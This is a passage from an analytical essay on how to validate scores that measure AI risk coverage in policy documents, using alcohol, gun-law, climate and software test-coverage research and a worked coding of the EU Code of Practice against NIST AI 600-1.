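**construct = effects of the indicators, added up + everything else that affects it**

A coverage score is a composite, so its ticks and weights determine it completely. Representing adequacy would require the second equation, where "everything else" includes inspectors, budgets, courts and older laws. Using the score to measure adequacy assumes that this term is small, or at least similar for all the policies being compared.

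Formative items also get part of their meaning from what they are used to explain. Franke and colleagues give the example of adding up how much beer, wine and spirits people drink. The total measures alcohol if it is used to explain drunkenness, but liquid or calories if it is used to explain how full people feel.

They derive a test from this. If several items affect two outcomes only through a single construct, each item must affect those outcomes in the same proportion. Suppose alcohol slows reactions twice as much as it slurs speech, on some common scale. Beer, wine and spirits should each show that two-to-one ratio, and a drink that doesn't must be acting through something besides alcohol.

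Coverage is probably not a single property through which policies reduce different harms. Rules on fraud should reduce fraud losses a lot and discrimination hardly at all, and the reverse should hold for rules on discrimination. The total can still be a convenient summary, but the entries should appear beside it so that readers can see what it combines.

Prabhakar and colleagues keep their five category scores visible for a similar purpose. In their default total, a 5 for socioeconomic impact and innovation offsets a 1 for risk governance and safety, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell that portfolio from one that scores 3 on both.

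### Find the choice that decides the ranking

By this stage a researcher has chosen a taxonomy, documents, a threshold, weights and a rule for combining the entries. The OECD handbook recommends two ways to check how much these choices matter. *Uncertainty analysis* estimates how much the final scores could change if the choices and the data were different. *Sensitivity analysis* estimates how much of that change comes from each choice.

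The handbook suggests changing, among other things, which indicators are included, how missing data are filled in, and how the indicators are weighted and combined. It also suggests allowing for errors in the data, which in a coverage study means allowing for the coder's mistakes.

As a small example with policies A and B, suppose we are unsure whether to use an arithmetic or geometric mean, whether weapons should count for a third or half of the score, and whether a vague weapons clause in Policy A deserves 0.1 or 0.3. These choices give eight combinations. The table shows A's score minus B's for each one, so A leads where the number is positive.

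| Rule and weight on weapons | Clause scored 0.1 | Clause scored 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one third | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Arithmetic, one half | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Geometric, one third | −0.14 | +0.07 |
| Geometric, one half | −0.23 | +0.01 |

In the uncertainty analysis, A leads in five of the eight combinations, so the ranking isn't secure. In the sensitivity analysis, scoring the clause at 0.3 instead of 0.1 moves the average difference by 0.15, changing the rule moves it by 0.13, and changing the weight moves it by 0.08.

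The most useful next step is therefore to reread the clause, perhaps with a lawyer. If it deserves a score of 0.3, A leads under every rule and weight in the table. If it deserves 0.1, A leads only with an arithmetic mean and the smaller weight.

A real study has more choices, but ten choices with two options each give only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can run in seconds. The researcher can then report the range of ranks each policy receives. A stable ranking may still be wrong, however. The handbook says plainly that robustness alone can't guarantee a sensible index, because the index must also be based on a sound idea of what it measures.

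### What 684 federal documents say, and how briefly

The studies so far compare policies with a list of risks. Hung and colleagues also compare coverage with an estimate of need. Their 684 US federal documents had their last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The language model scored them on 14 sectors of the economy as well as on the 24 MIT entries.

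Besides breadth, the study measures each risk's *depth*. This is the share of documents mentioning the risk that give it "good" coverage, the highest of the scale's three levels. These are some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
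| Lack of robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 | 44% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

Only the first four risks appear in more than 30% of the documents. One of those is governance failure, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has warned that its model handles that risk badly. No risk gets good coverage in even half of the documents that mention it.

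Depth is a share of a share, so it is easy to misread. Toxic content has twice the depth of attacks on AI systems, but four times as many documents cover attacks well. One more document with good coverage of multi-agent risks would double their depth to 22%. Adding a column with the number of documents prevents most misreadings.

Hung and colleagues consider two explanations for the brevity. Legislators may be allowing flexibility, or they may be practising symbolic governance, which means acknowledging a risk without adding anything enforceable to address it. We can't tell which from the length and detail of a text.

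The sectors are just as uneven.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Scientific services | 392 | 57% | 41% |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
| Management and support services | 36 | 5% | 0% |
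| Hotels, restaurants and other services | 33 | 5% | 6% |

This is partly due to who wrote the documents. Federal bodies often write about what federal bodies should do, so public administration would rank near the top even if it faced little danger from AI.

### Finance, health care and a pair of swapped labels

To measure need, Hung and colleagues use the same Delphi panel that estimated the severity of the 24 risks. The experts also rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable").

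Finance gets a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet for each of the taxonomy's seven domains, fewer than 30% of the documents that mention it also mention finance. This is the largest mismatch of any sector when only breadth of coverage counts, and finance and health care have the two largest when depth counts too.

The study's most vivid example is that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. Anyone who quotes it should first check which documents it refers to, because the paper's appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons. The paper also numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons 4.3, the reverse of the original taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues.

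The row headed fraud lists 160 documents, and the row headed cyberattacks and weapons lists 112. The numbering and definitions match the original taxonomy and only the names are out of place, so 160 may be the count for cyberattacks and weapons. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell, but someone with the underlying data could check by opening a few of the documents behind each count.

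The two main findings about risks hold either way, because both entries have a breadth below 30% and a depth below 50%. The comparison with need is less robust, because if the experts' ratings for fraud were matched with the documents on weapons, the results for those two risks would be wrong in every sector.

### Two formulas for the mismatch

To compare ratings with documents, Hung and colleagues put both on a scale from 0 to 1:

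**vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4**

**sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk**

The *attention divergence* uses breadth alone:

**attention divergence = vulnerability − sector share**

The *integrated governance divergence* brings in depth, here the share of documents on that risk and sector that give good coverage:

**adjusted depth = 0.1 + (0.9 × depth)**

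**integrated divergence = vulnerability − √(sector share × adjusted depth)**

The square root gives the geometric mean of the two numbers, so frequent mentions of a sector can't fully make up for thin treatment. The 0.1 floor keeps the product from falling to zero when every mention is brief.

For example, a cell might have a vulnerability rating of 5, a sector share of 0.20 and an assumed depth of 0.40. Its rescaled vulnerability is (5 − 1) ÷ 4, or 1. Its attention divergence is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. Its adjusted depth is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.40), or 0.46. The square root of 0.20 × 0.46 is about 0.30, so the integrated divergence is about 1 − 0.30, or 0.70.

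The divergence shrank when depth was included, even though most of the documents were shallow. This happens whenever adjusted depth is higher than the sector share. The opposite happens to a sector that many documents mention. With the same rating, a share of 0.60 and a depth of 0.30, the divergence grows from 0.40 to 0.53. The study finds that information and national security look worse when depth is included, and this arithmetic is probably part of the reason. A change between the two indices doesn't by itself show that a sector's coverage is deep or shallow.

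Each sector has 24 of these cells. The study combines them with a root mean square:

**composite divergence = √(average of the 24 squared divergences)**

### What the index counts as a mismatch

Squaring removes the minus signs. Suppose a sector has a vulnerability of 0.5 for every risk. The composite is 0.20 if its share is 0.3 throughout, meaning documents mention it less than its rating would suggest, and also if its share is 0.7 throughout, meaning they mention it more. A high composite is therefore not necessarily a sign of neglect. Publishing separate averages for the positive and negative cells would fix this.

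Squaring also makes large divergences count for more, as Hung and colleagues point out. A sector with a divergence of 0.4 on every risk gets 0.40, while a sector with 0.8 on half the risks and zero on the rest gets 0.57, although its average divergence is the same. A serious mismatch may deserve more attention than many slight ones, but giving it more weight in the formula is a value judgement.

The way divergence is calculated makes most values positive, as the study acknowledges, because experts gave most sectors medium or high ratings and few documents mention many sectors. For a rating of 5, the attention divergence reaches zero only if every document on the risk mentions the sector, but a rule on fraud in hospitals, for example, has no need to discuss banks.

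Such a rule would even make finance look worse. Suppose ten documents deal with fraud and two of them mention finance, so finance's share is 0.20. Congress then passes ten laws on fraud in hospitals. Finance's share drops to 2 out of 20, or 0.10, and its divergence rises from 0.80 to 0.90, although banks and their customers have lost no protection.

Neglected risks can also appear adequately covered, because the sector share doesn't account for how many documents mention the risk. If only one document in the collection dealt with a risk, and it mentioned finance, the share for finance would be 100% and the attention divergence zero. Small counts also make the results unstable. Nine documents cover multi-agent risks, so each one moves a sector's share by 11 percentage points, and that row has the same weight in the composite as the row with 332 documents.

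AI welfare is the extreme case, because no document mentions it and its share would be zero divided by zero. The study treats the share as zero, so each sector's full vulnerability becomes its divergence, and says that this raises all the composite scores. But compared with leaving AI welfare out, this can raise or lower a composite. Several sectors have a rating of 1 for AI welfare, which becomes a divergence of zero and lowers their composites. The ratings are doubtful in any case, because AI welfare never fitted the Delphi survey.

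### How robust is the ranking of sectors?

In one of two checks, Hung and colleagues removed AI welfare. Finance still had the largest mismatch on breadth, and the main changes were swaps between adjacent positions. Information changed places with trade, transport and utilities in the breadth ranking, and with national security in the ranking that includes depth.

In the other check, they lowered the depth floor from 0.1 to 0.05, and health care and national security changed places. They describe the overall pattern as robust, which is fair, but the swap affects one of their main findings. Finance and health care had the two largest mismatches under the original floor, but national security replaces health care in the top two under the lower one. The result for finance is therefore firmer than the result for health care.

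The checks omit most of the OECD's list. They don't test other ways of combining the 24 cells or other weights for the risks. They also don't account for the language model's mistakes, which the study leaves for future work. The study counts a narrow bill and a major executive order as one document each, which it says may misrepresent coverage.

Hung and colleagues say the scores show a relative mismatch and not "a demonstrated absence or failure of regulation", which is a more modest claim than the word "governance" in the index's name suggests. They also accept that an expert rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity, so the composites can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap.

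If only the order means anything, it may be simpler to compare orders directly. For each risk, a researcher could list the pairs of sectors in which the more vulnerable one gets fewer mentions. Finance and public administration would often be such a pair. Finance has a rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, and public administration is rated above 4 for only three, so finance is rated more vulnerable for at least 14. Yet in every domain, more than half of the documents mention public administration and fewer than 30% mention finance.

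This comparison needs no common unit, depth floor or square root, and anyone can check it against the published ratings and counts. It still leaves out the general law that banks already have to follow.

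## Test the score against outcomes

The checks so far compare policy texts only with lists, expert opinions and other texts, so a coverage score can pass all of them even if it has no relation to harm. Kane's extrapolation step, from score to adequacy, needs evidence that places with higher scores suffer less of the harm their policies address.

Psychometricians call this *criterion evidence*. A university that selects students by an entrance exam can check a few years later whether those with higher marks earned better degrees. The degrees are the criterion, something outside the exam that the marks should predict.

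### Nobody seems to have done this for AI

No published study appears to relate the coverage of AI policies to later incidents, compliance or enforcement. The closest is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which compares 480 cases from the AI Incident Database with duties such as monitoring, incident reporting and impact assessment. But every case in the sample is a failure, and testing whether coverage prevents incidents would also require data on places and periods without them. The sample also excludes scams and impersonation, so it can't be used to test a rule on voice-cloning fraud.

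*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) forecasts incidents and simulates different ways of supervising AI. In its average scenario, incidents reach about 1,000 a month by 2030. The forecast uses exponential smoothing, which extends the trend in past counts, so it can't show whether any policy changed that trend.

A proper study is difficult because AI laws are new and incident counts are a poor measure of harm. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and one person supplied 23%. If that person stopped submitting for a year, the count could fall by almost a quarter with no change in harm. The incidents also mostly involve systems from American companies, so a comparison between countries would partly measure where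 developers are based.

Databases also differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database includes cases where an AI system "very nearly" caused harm, while recent laws tend to define narrower categories of harm. Official reports may not help much. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, only six of which set a definite deadline. Many countries rely on reporting channels built for other purposes, and even a serious AI failure may not trigger them if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

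A law that reduces harm can still increase the number of reported harms. Suppose AI systems cause 100 harms a year in a country and people report 10% of them. A new law cuts the harms to 60 but also requires reporting, and the share reported rises to 50%. The official count triples from 10 to 30, even though actual harms fall by 40%.

Harm also leads to laws, which is called *reverse causation*. A government may write a detailed fraud law because its citizens are losing a lot of money to fraud. A researcher who compared countries in that year would then find more coverage where there was more fraud.

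Finally, there aren't many jurisdictions to compare. With 20 jurisdictions and 24 entries, a regression estimating the effect of each entry would have more unknowns than data points, and so no unique solution. Even 50 American states may be too few. *Response to comments* (2016) defends a study of state gun laws against the criticism that 25 predictors and 50 data points can give unstable results.

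A more practical test would start with one taxonomy entry and an outcome that someone already records for another reason. Banks count their fraud losses whether or not a country has an AI law, so a researcher could compare those losses before and after several countries adopt rules on voice cloning in different years. This would test a rule rather than a coverage score, but the score can't measure adequacy if the rules it counts have no effect.

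### Alcohol laws and binge drinking

Alcohol policy researchers have much better data. American states regulate alcohol in dozens of ways, and a large telephone survey asks adults across the country how much they drink.

For *A new scale of the U.S. alcohol policy environment* (2014), Naimi, Blanchette and colleagues collected data on 29 policies in the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2000 to 2010. A panel of experts helped them rate the policies for efficacy and implementation. They then used each state's score to predict binge drinking there the following year.

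They tried five ways of combining the policies, four of which used the ratings as weights. With every method, including the unweighted one, states with higher scores had less binge drinking. Scores that used the efficacy and implementation ratings fitted the drinking data best, and in one model without other variables the score accounted for 31% of the variation in binge drinking.

Every pair of the five scores had a correlation above 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is a low minimum for scores built from the same 29 policies, because at 0.50 one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in another.

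*The alcohol policy environment and policy subgroups as predictors of binge drinking*, by Xuan, Blanchette and colleagues, used data on the same 29 policies to study individual drinkers. A score 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% lower odds of binge drinking.

In *Evaluating the relationship between binge drinking rates and a replicable measure* (2019), Silver, Macinko and colleagues then built a score without expert weights. A lawyer read the statutes and gave points in 18 categories for features such as penalties and a lack of exemptions. In data from almost two million interviews, a score 10 points higher was associated with 9% lower odds of binge drinking, nearly the same result.

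However, the two scores differed considerably for some states. Their correlation was 0.66, and when Silver and colleagues divided the states into five equal groups by each score, 12 states landed at least two groups apart. A score can therefore predict drinking across the country and still be a poor basis for judging that one state's laws are weak. People who use AI coverage scores to rank countries need evidence about individual countries, which is harder to get.

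Local attitudes could also explain part of the link, as the Recovery Research Institute's *How Effective are State Public Policies on Reducing Binge Drinking?* points out. Utah had the highest score in 2009. Many of its residents belong to a church that forbids alcohol, so they would probably drink little under any law, and they may also support strict laws. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for religion. In their data, the average state score rose by only 3 points in five years, while the gap between the highest and lowest states was about 45 points. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from comparing different states, not from tracking a state as its laws changed.

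These scores leave out enforcement because good data on it isn't collected everywhere. The Recovery Research Institute's *Does Alcohol Policy Enforcement Decrease Harmful Drinking?* summarises another study, which found less binge drinking in states with high enforcement than in states with low enforcement. Binge drinking didn't differ significantly between states with strong policies overall and states with average ones.

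The alcohol studies are good evidence that a policy score can be related to an outcome, but they counted policies that states had in force, such as beer taxes, which earlier research had already linked to less drinking. Most AI coverage studies instead record whether a document names a danger. The closest equivalent for AI would be a count of measures that other research had already shown to work, and nobody has a list of such measures for most of the 24 entries in the MIT taxonomy.

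### Gun laws and deaths

*Firearm Legislation and Firearm-Related Fatalities in the United States* (Fleegler, Lee and colleagues) used a measure closer to a basic coverage score. It gave each state one point for each of 28 possible gun laws, then compared the totals with gun deaths from 2007 to 2010. States in the top quarter had at least nine of the laws, and states in the bottom quarter had two or fewer.

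After adjusting for age, poverty, unemployment and other factors, they found a gun death rate 42% lower in the states with the most laws (95% confidence interval, 8% to 63% lower). The absolute difference was 6.64 deaths per 100,000 people a year, of which suicides made up 6.25 and homicides 0.40.

Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician who studies gun violence, criticised the study in a commentary that the Los Angeles Times reported in *More gun laws reduce violent deaths. Or do they?* (2013). He objected that nobody had shown the score to be reliable or meaningful, and that it treated all laws as equally effective. States with strict laws probably have fewer gun owners to begin with, and guns cross state borders. He concluded that the study gave "no firm guidance" about which laws work.

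The scoring table illustrates the objection about equal effects. A state got one point for requiring background checks on all gun sales and one point for not forcing employers to allow guns in the company parking lot. A permit system could earn up to five points, because the table listed fingerprinting, safety training and other parts separately. Splitting an entry in a risk taxonomy creates the same problem.

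Fleegler and colleagues had a partial answer, since their results hardly changed when they repeated the analysis with weights from a gun-control organisation. *A comparison and analysis of seven gun law permissiveness scales* (Reeping, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) later compared scales from both sides of the gun debate, including law counts, expert scores and a magazine's ranking. The average correlation between the scales was 0.77, and scales from opposite sides correlated at 0.74. When Reeping and colleagues repeated the earlier analysis with each scale, looser laws were associated with more gun deaths every time.

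They suggest that the scales agree because states tend to pass gun laws in packages, so a state with strict rules on carrying guns will usually have strict background checks too. The choice of laws to include in a scale then matters less. AI policies may not come in packages like that, since a country that regulates deepfakes may have no rules on water use by data centers.

Agreement among the scales doesn't resolve Wintemute's point about gun ownership. When Fleegler and colleagues adjusted for ownership, the link with suicide weakened, and the link with homicide was significant for only one group of states. The data fit two explanations. Laws may save lives by reducing the number of guns, in which case adjusting for ownership hides part of their effect, or they may be easier to pass where there are already few guns, in which case leaving ownership out overstates their effect. The researchers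 also had to estimate ownership from the share of suicides involving a gun, which includes some of the same deaths they were trying to explain.

Wintemute found it odd that laws aimed mainly at crime had their strongest link with suicide. The pattern persisted in *State Gun Laws and Firearm-Related Homicides and Suicides, 2017-2022*, where gun-law scores accounted for 65% of the variation in suicides between states in 2022 but only 10% of the variation in homicides. Laws that make guns harder to buy could well prevent suicides, but the pattern still shows why researchers should look at several outcomes. If countries with high coverage of AI risks had less voice-cloning fraud and also fewer house fires, it would probably be because those countries were richer or better run.

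The total also combined laws whose links to deaths differed. Of the five categories of law in the original study, only background checks had a significant link with suicides, homicides and total deaths. *Firearm Laws and Firearm Homicides*, a later review by Lee, Fleegler and Farrell (2016), found the strongest evidence of an effect on homicides for background checks and purchase permits, while the effect of many other laws was uncertain. A state with a score of 5 that wanted to save lives would have done better to find out which laws work than to pass the ones it lacked.

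### Counting climate policies

A country can have many climate policies that require very little. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) therefore separates the number of policies from their intensity.

Suppose one country has ten climate policies, each with an intensity of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another has two, each with an intensity of 0.8. The first country leads 10 to 2 on a simple count, but the second leads 1.6 to 1.0 if we add up the intensities. AI coverage scores have the same weakness as the simple count when ten leaflets raise them more than two enforced statutes do.

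Both numbers measure policy output, meaning what governments adopt. Researchers still have to compare them with emissions, which can also fall because of a recession or a mild winter. *Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs* (Ye, 2025) combines the depth and breadth of policies in 35 major emitters from 1990 to 2020 and calls the result "ambition". That term would suit many AI coverage scores better than "adequacy", because a government can be ambitious and still fail to achieve its goals.

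### What programmers learned about coverage

Software engineers also use a coverage score. Before releasing a program, they run a collection of automated tests called a *test suite*. *Code coverage* is the share of the program that the tests run. If a program has 1,000 statements and the tests run 700 of them, its statement coverage is 70%.

Engineers hope that tests with high coverage will find more faults, and they can check this by experiment. They plant small mistakes in a program, for instance by changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10", and count how many the tests catch.

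Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether suites with higher coverage caught more planted faults in five large Java programs. They built 31,000 suites, each with 3 to 3,000 randomly chosen tests. Suites with higher coverage caught many more faults, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlations were always lower. For Apache POI, a correlation of 0.94 dropped to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, correlations of at least 0.80 dropped to nearly zero.

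They also measured how many faults each suite caught in the code it ran, which they compare to depth. In one program, suites with higher coverage did worse on this measure because they ran a lot of code without checking it well. A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault, just as a law can mention fraud without doing anything about it.

Stricter kinds of code coverage gave engineers little more information about which tests were good, because the three kinds in the study had correlations of about 0.9 with one another. People who hope to fix a policy score with a more demanding rubric should check that it changes the results before adopting it.

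### The argument over test-suite size

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They compared about 250 Java projects and found a strong link between coverage and fault detection, and adding the number of tests to their model didn't improve it. Readers on Hacker News and Reddit discussed Inozemtseva and Holmes's result, and Gopinath expressed concern about those discussions in a reply, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015).

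Six years later, Holmes and Gopinath tried to settle the matter in a paper they wrote with several colleagues. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that holding size constant can be misleading. Developers add tests in order to check more of the program. If suites grow because developers want better coverage, then removing the effect of size also removes part of the effect of coverage. The fall in the correlation fits this explanation as well as it fits the original one.

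Chen and colleagues therefore ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. They added tests one at a time, keeping each only if it raised coverage, and compared the resulting set with the same number of tests drawn at random. The tests chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. So coverage is useful for deciding which test to add next, even if it is a weak measure of a finished suite's quality.

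A similar experiment could test the MIT taxonomy as a checklist. A company could have all its design teams review their designs for the same amount of time, but give only half the teams the 24 entries. Outside reviewers could then count the serious problems each half missed. This would be much easier than a study of whole countries, and it would test the use that Slattery and colleagues suggest.

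Chen and colleagues also found that if scores follow a bell curve, their correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1, and the maximum is lower for rare outcomes such as disasters. The maximum is about 0.8 when the outcome occurs in half of the cases and 0.58 when it occurs in 10% of them. If 10% of countries had a major AI incident, a coverage score with a correlation of 0.40 might look mediocre, even though that is more than two thirds of the highest possible value.

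### Longer documents get more ticks

Longer policies tend to cover more risks, much as larger test suites tend to cover more code. Longer policies may also be associated with less harm, because a government with more staff may both write longer laws and enforce them better. Coverage would then be associated with less harm even if naming more risks had no effect.

With the earlier assumption of a 2% chance per page for each risk, we can estimate how many ticks to expect from a document with *n* pages:

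**expected ticks = 24 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)**

Suppose a 10-page law gets 8 ticks, a score of 33%, and a 40-page law gets 13, a score of 54%. But the formula predicts 4.4 ticks for 10 pages and 13.3 for 40, so the short law mentions nearly twice as many risks as expected for its length, while the long law mentions about as many as expected. In a real study, researchers would estimate the relationship between length and ticks from the other documents instead of assuming 2%.

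The warning from Chen and colleagues also applies to adjusting for length. A law that sets rules for fraud, hiring and weapons needs more pages than one that covers only fraud, so the adjustment would penalize the broader law for covering more risks. Researchers should report the results with and without the adjustment. If a ranking changes, they should check whether the extra pages contain duties or introductory text.

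Low coverage is also a weaker warning for policy than for code. Inozemtseva and Holmes accept that low code coverage can be a useful warning, because a test can't find a fault in code that it never runs. But a policy can reduce a risk without mentioning it, and an older law that the researcher didn't score can reduce it too.

### When drafters write for the score

Inozemtseva and Holmes also warn that developers who aim for a fixed level of coverage are unlikely to produce effective tests. A programmer who needs to reach 80% coverage can write tests that run the code without checking anything.

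A drafter can raise a policy's score to 100% by adding one paragraph that names every missing risk. This could destroy a relationship between scores and outcomes that was real when researchers first measured it. For example, suppose five countries with strong regulators score 60% and five with weak regulators score 30%, so the score is a good guide to the strength of the regulator. If the bottom five respond to a published ranking by adding such a paragraph, they reach 100% while the others stay at 60%, and the countries with the weakest regulators now have the highest scores.

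Asking for specific measures makes the score harder to inflate, but a drafter can still write "providers shall take appropriate steps to prevent" 24 times with a different ending each time. Even writing 24 full paragraphs of procedures costs less than employing one inspector. Anyone who publishes a ranking every year should therefore check where new ticks appear. If most of them are in preambles or stock phrases added soon after the ranking comes out, the score no longer measures whatever it did before.

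### Checks that take days, not years

A researcher can't wait ten years for good data on AI harms, but can quickly check whether a score is sensible. One way is to edit a real law in known ways and score it again. With a language model classifying the text, this would take an afternoon.

| Change to the text | What should happen to the score | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every penalty and inspection power | It falls | The score ignores enforcement |
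| Add a paragraph that names all 24 risks | It barely moves | Drafters can raise it with empty words |
| Delete the preamble | It barely moves | It rewards explanation as much as duties |
| Replace "voice cloning" with a general ban that clearly includes it | It barely moves | It depends on AI vocabulary |

A score based on mentions would fail most of these tests by design, which is fine if its author claims only to count mentions.

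Researchers can also test the score on pairs of instruments that differ in strength for reasons everyone accepts, such as a binding statute and the voluntary code it replaced, or an act before and after parliament removed its fines. Both instruments in a pair should cover the same subject and be about the same length. If the stronger instrument scores higher in at least nine of ten pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, because coin flips would do as well only 1.1% of the time. Seven of ten would be only weak evidence that the score tracks strength.

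The remaining check is to compare the scores with independent expert ratings. Suppose experts who haven't seen the scores rank five laws by how much they expect each to reduce harm. *Spearman's correlation* measures how well two rankings agree:

**correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

If the coverage score ranks the laws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the experts rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.80. A random ranking of five laws would agree at least this well about 7% of the time, so a test with 15 or 20 laws would be better.

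The choice of experts matters more than the formula. People who helped write the taxonomy may reward laws that use its vocabulary, and people who have only read the laws may, like the coders, be impressed by long preambles. The organisers could follow Reeping and colleagues in using raters with opposed interests, such as a consumer group and a software industry association. They should also include people who see the laws at work, such as inspectors, fraud investigators and lawyers who represent victims.

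## A worked comparison of two instruments

Suppose a government is drafting AI rules, and an adviser recommends an American document as the model because it "covers more of the risks of AI" than a European one. Both documents are real, so we can test the claim by scoring them.

The European document is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It applies only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

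The American document is NIST AI 600-1 (2024), the Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It describes twelve risks, from invented facts to environmental damage, and suggests about 200 actions for organisations that design, develop or use generative AI.

### What the law says about each document

Both documents are voluntary. CSET describes the EU Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but the rules are binding. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

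Companies that sign the Code use it to show that they meet these duties, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign still have the duties and must show another way of meeting them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The US profile has no comparable statute behind it. NIST wrote the profile to carry out Executive Order 14110, and it remained in place after the government revoked the order in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues describe NIST's framework as still voluntary as of 15 August 2026, the cutoff date for this comparison.

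### Coding the two texts

A single coder produced the codes below, so they are an illustration of the method and not a finding about the two documents. The scale has four levels:

- **0:** the text doesn't mention the risk.
- **1:** the text mentions the risk.
- **2:** the text also specifies a measure against it, even an optional one.
- **3:** the measure carries out a binding duty, here one of those in Article 55.

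Each risk goes under only the closest entry, so harmful manipulation counts as disinformation at scale and not also as fraud. An instrument gets credit for covering governance failure only if it has a provision on unclear liability, outdated rules or regulators who know too little.

In the last column, a section sign marks a description of a risk, and a code such as MS-2.7-007 marks a suggested action.

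| MIT entry | EU chapter | US profile |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 1: Appendix 1.1 | 2: §2.6; MS-2.11-001 |
| Toxic content | 1: Appendix 1.1 | 2: §2.3; MG-3.2-005 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0 | 2: §2.6; MS-2.11-002 |
| Loss of privacy | 1: Appendix 1.1 | 2: §2.4; MP-4.1-001 |
| Attacks on AI systems | 3: Measure 6.2; Appendix 4 | 2: §2.9; MS-2.7-007 |
| False or misleading information | 1: Appendix 1.1 | 2: §2.2; MS-2.5-003 |
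| Loss of a shared reality | 0 | 1: §2.8 |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 3: Appendix 1.4(4); Measure 4.1 | 2: §2.8; MP-5.1-002 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3: Appendix 1.4(1) and (3); Measure 4.1 | 2: §2.1 and §2.9; GV-1.3-003 |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 1: Appendix 1.1 | 2: §2.8; MS-2.6-006 |
| Overreliance | 1: Appendix 1.3.3(13) | 2: §2.7; MS-2.5-004 |
| Loss of human agency | 0 | 0 |
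| Concentration of power | 1: Appendix 1.1 | 0 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 0 | 1: §2 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 0 | 2: §2.10; MG-3.1-004 |
| Competitive dynamics | 0 | 0 |
| Governance failure | 3: Measures 7.7 and 9.3 | 2: GV-6.2-007 |
| Environmental harm | 1: Appendix 1.1 | 2: §2.5; MS-2.12-003 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3: Appendix 1.4(2); Measure 4.1 | 0 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3: Measures 3.2 and 4.1 | 2: GV-1.2-002 |
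| Lack of robustness | 1: Appendix 1.3.2(6) | 2: MS-4.2-002 |
| Lack of transparency | 2: Measures 3.5 and 5.1(8) | 2: MS-2.9-001 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 2: Appendix 1.3.2(9); Measure 5.1(7) | 0 |

NIST tags every action in the US profile with the risks it addresses, but the tags aren't reliable enough to use for coding the profile. One action is to test whether a model reveals personal or biometric information, but none of its three tags is "Data Privacy". Another, on safety to physical environments, has the tag for dangerous, violent or hateful content but not the environmental one.

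Another coder could easily have chosen some of the codes differently. The EU chapter's examples of risks include "non-human welfare", which probably means animals but could include AI systems, and "economic security", which may or may not mean people's jobs. They also include risks to democratic processes, which a generous coder might count under the loss of a shared reality. The tick for overreliance is based only on a phrase about inappropriate use of a model, so a strict coder would drop it.

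In the US profile, the tick for inequality and worse jobs depends on a passing reference to labour markets. A generous coder would also tick multi-agent risks, because the profile warns of correlated failures when many organisations use the same model. They might even tick the category for AI pursuing its own goals, because of a single reference to "misalignment between systems and users".

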